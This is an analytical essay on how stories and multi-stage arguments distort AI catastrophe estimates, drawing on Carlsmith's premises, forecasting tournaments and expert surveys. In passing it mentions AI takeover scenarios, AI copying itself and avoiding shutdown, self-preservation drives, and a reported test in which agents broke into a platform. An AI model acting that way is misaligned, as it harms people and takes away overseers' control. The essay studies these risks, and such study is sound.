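A story may make an event seem more likely even if it doesn't explain why the event would happen. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) described an experiment in which 97 undergraduates were asked, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking students to explain the result as well made no further difference. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) reported a similar effect with people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime.

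Carroll's second experiment had a more mixed result. Students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would play in a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its win–loss record didn't change. Students could also picture these events easily. Human extinction is much harder to picture, so imagining it might have a weaker effect, or the effect might depend more on how well somebody else had described it.

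Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a more general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different estimates. "Unpacking" a description, by listing some of the cases it covers, usually raises the estimate. People tend to think death from "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" is more likely than death from an accident, although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

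Experts do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some of the doctors estimated the probabilities of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. For the others, the list named three more illnesses, and they gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The two figures should have been equal, because the first group's "none of the above" included those three illnesses. In the same study, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

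The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21% chance of dying, which adds up to 99%. So people give too much weight to possibilities that are spelled out, compared with those left vague, rather than simply overestimating the chance of whatever they are asked about.

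Most writing on AI catastrophe, such as Axios's list of dangers, details the ways things could go wrong but groups all the ways they could go right into one vague alternative. Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, that would mean describing how companies might catch a misaligned system early, how a takeover might fail halfway, or how progress might stall, in as much detail as *AI 2027* describes its race. The Centre for Future Generations does some of this in its set of scenarios.

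Adding numbers to the list can reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that seven kinds of flea could transmit it. Others read the same list with a probability for each kind, mostly around 8%, adding up to 58%. People who saw the separate probabilities thought the infection was less likely. The effect was the same for good and bad outcomes. They argue that each small number makes people think of reasons why the outcome won't happen, and that people combine those thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding. Giving a percentage for each item in a list of ten ways that AI might cause a disaster could therefore make the list reassuring rather than frightening.

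### How well the findings hold up

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) retested the Linda result in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, publishing their plan before collecting data from 1,032 people. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, a format that critics had expected to remove the error. The error remained, with average answers of about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for feminist bank tellers. Rewording the question to make it clearer that both had to be true of the same person made no difference.

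But the effect did not appear for their other character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People thought that about 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists, so they logically rated the combination as less common. A detail that suits the character or explains the outcome doesn't always make a description seem more likely. A detail that clashes with the rest usually makes it seem less likely, as when Tversky and Kahneman described a man who was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby.

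Incentives and discussion also help. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda question and found far fewer errors when people earned a small reward for the right answer. The error rate also fell sharply when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three rather than two. The economists doubted that the error mattered much for real economic decisions. However, Tversky and Kahneman had found similar mistakes in a dice game with substantial payoffs, so money alone does not reliably prevent the error.

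Discussion probably works because somebody in the group notices that one statement includes the other. This is easy to notice in two short sentences about a bank teller, and harder in a long narrative. The *AI 2027* team consulted many readers, but a reader who comments on whether each month follows from the one before will tend to make the story more coherent, and coherence makes a conjunction seem likely.

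### Chains, routes and shared premises

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the chance of all six is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

or about one in four. The condition "if the earlier ones have happened" is important. If 80% were the chance of each step considered separately, the chance of all six could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps were related.

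Now suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with only a 3% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

which is the same as for the chain. A reader who judges by how likely each part sounds will probably find the six likely steps much more convincing than the ten unlikely routes. Tversky and Kahneman warned about exactly this. They thought people would favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

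Whether an AI takeover looks like a chain of steps or a collection of separate routes depends partly on whether the scenario is told from the AI's side or the developers'. The AI's plan requires many steps to succeed, while the developers face a takeover if any one of many safeguards fails.

But the ten routes are rarely independent. Suppose that they all require one shared premise, for example that AI systems develop goals their makers didn't intend, and that this has a 30% chance. If it is true, each route has a 10% chance, and otherwise none of them can happen. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, as before, but the total is lower:

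$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 0.20$$

Adding more routes can bring the combined probability closer to 30% but never past it. An eleventh route gives people who doubt the shared premise no reason to change their minds, and those who accept it have little reason to care if one of the ten is blocked. This explains much of the frustration on both sides of arguments about particular AI scenarios.

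### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate AI risk by breaking it into a chain of steps is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith first made it public in April 2021, while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

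| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power wrongly are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
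| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the events of a story. He didn't assume that AI would improve suddenly, that one system would dominate, or that anybody would die. Sable's overnight escape would satisfy his premises, and so would a slow loss of control to many competing systems. His 5% is therefore an estimate for many scenarios combined, and any one of them must be less likely.

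He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also distrusted the general picture because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions are usually wrong. Like him, most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI, and he expected this to distort his judgement in ways that were hard to correct.

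In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. Modest changes to each step are enough to produce a rise that large. Raising all six probabilities by ten percentage points (or to 100%, for the last one) brings the total to nearly 13%, and lowering all six by ten points brings it below 2%, so people who disagree slightly about each step can reach very different totals.

The estimate also changes as evidence about the early premises comes in. Companies are now competing to build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so 80% looks low for the second premise. Anyone who accepts the first two premises as true gets about 10% from Carlsmith's figures for the remaining four. Those figures should probably change too. When he assessed how hard it would be to control an AI's objectives, Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress. If capable AI arrives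 decades before 2070, the first premise will be true, and the third will be more likely because researchers will have had much less time.

The fourth and fifth premises are connected in a similar way. Carlsmith expected early failures to alert people, perhaps leading to recalls, new laws or international agreements. If AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), those responses haven't worked well enough. That makes them more likely to fail again, though such a large disaster might also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith tried to balance these two effects when he assigned 40% to the fifth premise.

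### The objection to multiplying stages

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation tends to produce probabilities that are far too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

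Yudkowsky identified three errors that people make when they multiply stages:

- They don't fully imagine how different the world must be if the earlier stages have happened. A Trump who had won four surprising victories was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.
- They overlook other routes to the same result, so that not every stage on the list is necessary.
- They avoid very high probabilities for individual stages, so anyone can make an outcome look improbable by adding more stages.

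Correcting only the last two stages wouldn't have changed Silver's forecast much. His own figures for the first four and the markets' 74% for the rest still give less than 5%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which states the objection more carefully, accepts that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's clearer mistake was in estimating Trump's chances once Trump had passed the first four stages.

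Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work a ridiculous example of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later.) Kaufman defended the method. He said he had already made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more cases where the method had been tried, and how useful it had been, before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time.

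Kaufman has the stronger argument. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any error must be in the numbers or the list of stages, and critics should say which. Carlsmith took the problem into account. He made his probabilities conditional, called the result a lower bound because there were other routes to catastrophe, and added a percentage point or two for them. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

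Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate a risk estimate as easily as listing many stages can shrink it, though the inflation gets less attention. People who hesitate to give a stage a probability as high as 97% may also hesitate to give a route one as low as 1%. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance but a cautious reader gives each of them 3%, the reader's estimate of the total risk is 26% when it should be under 10%.

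The experiments and Yudkowsky's objection are compatible. Detail tends to make a story seem more likely when people judge it as a whole, whereas dividing the story into stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make it seem less likely. The same AI scenario could plausibly get a high estimate from someone who read it as a narrative and a low one from someone who estimated each stage separately. Neither estimate deserves much trust if the two differ a lot.

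### Why the most likely story can be improbable and too fast

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, who writes for himself and not for the institute, warns that choosing the most plausible next event at every point produces a story that is likelier than any other single story but may still be very unlikely. If thirty events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only 4%.

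The story will also tend to be too fast. If a project has four stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18, the most likely sequence has no delays. It takes two years and has a probability of $0.6^4$, or about 13%. Any particular sequence with one delay has a probability of under 9%. But delays can happen in so many ways that the median project takes four years, twice as long as the most likely sequence.

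Harms compares this to the planning fallacy, in which building and software projects tend to overrun because their planners imagine each step going normally. He says events such as tariffs, a war over Taiwan or new laws could disrupt AI development. Other surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed it up, but he thinks not by as much as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down. In the prediction markets he looked at in April 2025, the most likely date for human-level AI was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031.

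Writers can't fix this simply by adding surprises. Harms points out that a few strange events would make the story's overall strangeness more realistic, but those particular events would probably not happen. *AI 2027* did try to include a realistic number of surprises, so his description of its method is slightly too simple. He also predicted that people would later call the story too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. He wished it had warned readers more prominently.

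Even so, Harms thought that losing control of AI was the most likely outcome, expected it only slightly later than in the story, and found the race ending more realistic than the slowdown. So a critic can show that the exact sequence of events is improbable without showing that the danger is small.

Later events in the story also depend on some details more than others. The AI Futures Project describes AI agents in 2025 that cost hundreds of dollars a month and make blunders that people laugh about online. These details make the story feel real, but almost nothing later would change if the agents were cheap. However, if AI never speeds up research, most of what follows can't happen on schedule. The scenario should be judged by how likely its essential steps are to happen in some form, and the other details shouldn't raise or lower that estimate.

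### Whether nuclear and pandemic stories have the same problem

This bias isn't specific to AI. The forecasters in Istanbul were thinking about a Cold War crisis, and a story in which a faulty radar leads a tired president to launch missiles probably makes nuclear war seem more likely than the words "nuclear war" do. The bias could be stronger for nuclear war and pandemics than for AI if imagining an event is what makes it seem more likely. Most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and remember COVID-19, but have only films to help them imagine an AI takeover. None of the experiments described here compared the three threats, so this is a guess.

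The estimate of over five billion deaths from a nuclear war also depends on several conditions being met together, because 4,400 weapons must explode, cities must burn in firestorms, soot must rise above the rain, and countries must stop trading food. If each had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen in only one in 16 large wars. But most of these conditions are matters of degree. If half as much soot rises, the famine is smaller but may still kill huge numbers of people. An AI takeover attempt, however, may end if the AI fails at an essential step, such as escaping detection.

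Measurement is the best protection against a persuasive story, since the amount of fuel in a city is the same however vividly someone describes the city burning. For natural pandemics, researchers can count how often pandemics of a given size have happened instead of working through a scenario step by step. That count includes causes nobody thought of, so it doesn't depend on how fully anyone has listed them. It can't provide a rate for extinction or for engineered pandemics.

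Some steps in the AI argument allow similar checks. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument into claims that roughly match Carlsmith's premises. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge, but they can't yet test in the same way whether power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity.

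Motives are the hardest thing to measure, whether they belong to a national leader, a terrorist or an AI. They are also the easiest thing for a skilled writer to supply. In the case of the businessman and his employee, adding one plausible motive was enough to change how students ranked a murder.

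## How do experts rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics, and what changes their minds?

The fullest attempt to have experts rate all three threats on one scale is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could also read another team's arguments.

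It is hard to pay people for accuracy when their forecasts can't be checked until 2100. For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar describes in an account of the AI results written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers got the highest scores. The organisers also offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

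These were the median estimates for 2100:

| Threat | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Extinction (specialists in that threat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

### Nuclear war first for catastrophe, AI first for extinction

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their catastrophe estimates by their extinction estimates gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to kill everyone. The answer is about one time in six for AI, one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 150 for pathogens. (This is only approximate, because the middle person on one question need not be the middle person on the other.)

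The teams' written arguments fit these numbers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would bother to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They disagreed widely about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

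Sceptics about AI also argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or that it might only have to succeed once. The two sides disagreed about what goals an AI would have and what it could do, whereas nuclear winter raised no question about goals.

Superforecasters' estimates for pathogens show a similar reversal. They thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%), but engineered ones were more than five times as likely to cause extinction (0.01% against 0.0018%). In both cases, the threat that could involve an intention to kill everyone ranks higher when the question is about extinction.

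The reversal did not appear among the specialists, whose estimates put AI first on both questions. For catastrophe, the AI specialists' median was 12% for AI, and the nuclear specialists' median was 8% for nuclear weapons. But each group rated its own subject, and people tend to choose a subject because they think it matters. The groups were also small, with about 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists.

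The biological figures are the least reliable. The organisers worried that discussing engineered pathogens might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about these risks only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no written arguments. According to the institute's account, 14 people took part as specialists in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. Superforecasters, and the experts as a whole, considered pathogens the least dangerous of the three risks. But those seven specialists gave a higher chance of extinction from pathogens than the nuclear specialists gave for nuclear weapons.

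The experts' ranking of the threats is probably more reliable than the very small probabilities they gave. The public's answers changed enormously when the question used odds instead of percentages, and nobody has tested how much the format affects experts' answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that forecasters don't know how to elicit probabilities this low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

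### What the forecasters had to go on

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which gave them a useful number for pandemics. Teams most often estimated that pathogens have killed over 1% of humanity within a five-year period at a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100. Most participants forecast a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance.

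Nuclear war was harder. No nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, so many forecasters started from a rate of zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero applied the statisticians' rule of three. If something hasn't happened in $n$ years, the rule gives an upper limit (at 95% confidence) of $3/n$ for its yearly rate. Here that is

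$$\frac{3}{77} \approx 3.9\% \text{ a year}$$

which isn't much help, because a rate of 3.9% would make a nuclear catastrophe about 95% likely by 2100. The rule therefore rules out hardly anything. Other forecasters counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, but one team admitted that adjustments of this kind are "very subjective".

There were no past AI catastrophes to count, so the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. The first question mattered a lot. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The AI specialists who answered raised theirs from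 2% to 6%. Even with the same assumption about when such AI would arrive, the specialists' estimate was six times as high as the superforecasters'.

Superforecasters also didn't always give the most resources to the threat they considered most likely. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. When superforecasters instead had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these threats, their final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded relative to nuclear risk. If so, they could consistently favor AI for additional money while believing that nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe.

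### Four months of argument

The tournament was meant to test persuasion as well as collect forecasts, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side moved the other much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support of the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried others would be.

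Some participants blamed the format of the discussions. In comments on the institute's announcement of the results, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These weaknesses are real, but they seem unlikely to explain everything, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. That pattern suggests their estimates partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

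Recruitment probably pushed the experts' figures up. The organisers advertised the tournament on the effective altruism movement's online forum (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*), and many of the movement's members consider AI one of the most serious threats. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI therefore comes from people who already took the idea seriously enough to spend months on it.

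Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seem to favour the lower estimates. In both groups, people with better scores gave lower probabilities of disaster, and the five AI specialists with the best scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This may reflect little more than familiarity, because superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

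### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

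In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the course of the study, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

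This time misunderstanding was not a good explanation for the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on it. Nobody has tried that, but if more time were going to help, one might have expected views to shift somewhat after 80 hours.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. They differed most on timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when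 AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

"Sceptic" is therefore a slightly misleading word for them. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affected the gap. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over a large and prosperous human population would not have counted. A reader of the published summary objected that his probabilities for extremely bad outcomes were much the same as the concerned group's, but that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

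### What they disagreed about

One disagreement was whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that it would still need people for a long list of tasks. RAND found the same obstacles when it studied how extinction could happen, and Cotra and Lee argued about them in their debate on self-sufficient AI. The concerned group expected a sufficiently capable AI to overcome these obstacles.

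Researchers were still making the physical objection in 2026. In a Business Insider report relayed that September by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who used to build DNA synthesisers, stressed how much laboratory work it takes to turn a computer's design for a virus into a dangerous virus (IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026)). Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said that equating the design with the virus was either dishonest or ignorant. This is a good objection to the idea that a chatbot could cause a pandemic unaided, but it has less force against an AI that has people working for it, as most of the detailed takeover scenarios assume.

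The groups also started from different assumptions about history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely from the outset. The concerned group thought about how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity's prospects to be poor once AI was much more capable than people. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates, and there is no obvious way to choose between them because we know of no species that has built its own successor.

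The concerned participants and the sceptics also disagreed about how much to trust arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were willing to give them weight, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for forecasting. A better argument would be unlikely to settle this, because it would probably have even more steps. Carlsmith's argument, for example, has six premises, which would give such a sceptic a reason to take his conclusion less seriously, however carefully he had chosen each probability.

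The sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw AI demonstrate dangerous abilities. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group would become more worried too.

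A tenfold increase sounds like a lot, but it would do little to bring the groups together on average. Someone who is reasoning consistently can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, so the sceptics' two possible future estimates must average out to their present one. If $x$ is their estimate when nothing of the kind has been found by 2030, then

$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times x = 0.1\%$$

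and $x$ is about 0.09%. In the case they considered 99% likely, in other words, their view would hardly change. Taking both groups together, the institute calculated that finding out the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups' other cruxes mostly differed, so evidence that would sway one group might not sway the other. The concerned participants would learn most from whether alignment research progressed and whether major powers went to war, which might cause a rush to build military AI. The sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI that sought power in harmful ways. Both groups thought they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds, presumably because only something surprising would cause that.

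A demonstration can also change minds only if people recognise it as one. When OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test in July 2026, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, saw it as an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task in a test environment that was not secure enough. Gomez was not in the study, but his reaction suggests how two people who agree to be guided by evidence could still differ over whether a particular event provides it.

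### How the short-range predictions turned out

Both exercises are now historical. The tournament's forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second project began a few weeks after GPT-4 appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

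Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

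The superforecasters did worse on every line, but this doesn't clearly show that the experts were right to be more worried. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect technology in general to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

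Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to believe, but people's accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was, from AI or anything else. The good short-range forecasters included both worried and unworried people.

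Superforecasters' errors about AI should still raise their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, unless something else has reassured them. They had said the risk would be more than four times as high if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, and AI has since progressed much faster than they expected. The size of the increase depends on the rest of their reasoning, including whether killing everyone would stay hard, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is not evidence about that.

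### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now regularly collects new forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale goes up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

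In nine months, without an organised debate, the superforecasters closed half of their gap with the experts. The question was about importance rather than danger, and most experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But the shift fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that they would respond to real-world events.

The next round, from 19 May to 10 June, covered catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

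| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if AI progress was rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, but only about 30% if progress was slow. These shares imply that the risk from everything other than AI is roughly five percentage points in either scenario. This calculation is crude because it combines medians, but it suggests that experts think faster AI progress adds a large new danger while leaving nuclear war, pandemics and other threats about as dangerous as before.

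Some panel members disagreed with that division, arguing that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. On this view, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning might count as an AI catastrophe, and the ranking of the three threats would depend on how such cases were classified. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. The forecasts group all non-AI causes together, so we can't tell from them which of those two now ranks second.

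These experts gave 10% even assuming rapid progress, lower than the 12% the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 without that assumption, even though AI advanced much faster than expected in between. This is most likely because they were different people, and the tournament had recruited more heavily among those already worried about extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to use the two figures to judge whether experts have become more or less concerned.

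The panel has also had trouble with wording. Some questions ask panelists to predict what the panel will later conclude, because there is no other agreed way to settle them. The institute had to revise its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal explained that it had misinterpreted the answers to one of these questions. Predicting that a quarter of the panel will eventually say something has happened is different from giving it a one-in-four chance of happening.

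### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran what is still the largest survey on extinction, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a narrower question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower wording apparently raised the estimate by naming a cause, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. About 15% of those contacted took part, and they spent minutes on the questions, while the tournament's participants had spent days.

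For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that its makers could always turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. Across both clusters, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks were overstated. Some people must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is consistent, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

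Only 21% of the respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Those who did were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Another counterexample is the sceptics of 2023, who spent a median of 80 hours learning the arguments and were about as sceptical afterwards.

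Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random: a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a more sober argument by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, or an ordinary news story about AI. None had a significant effect on people's views. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, and one respondent complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

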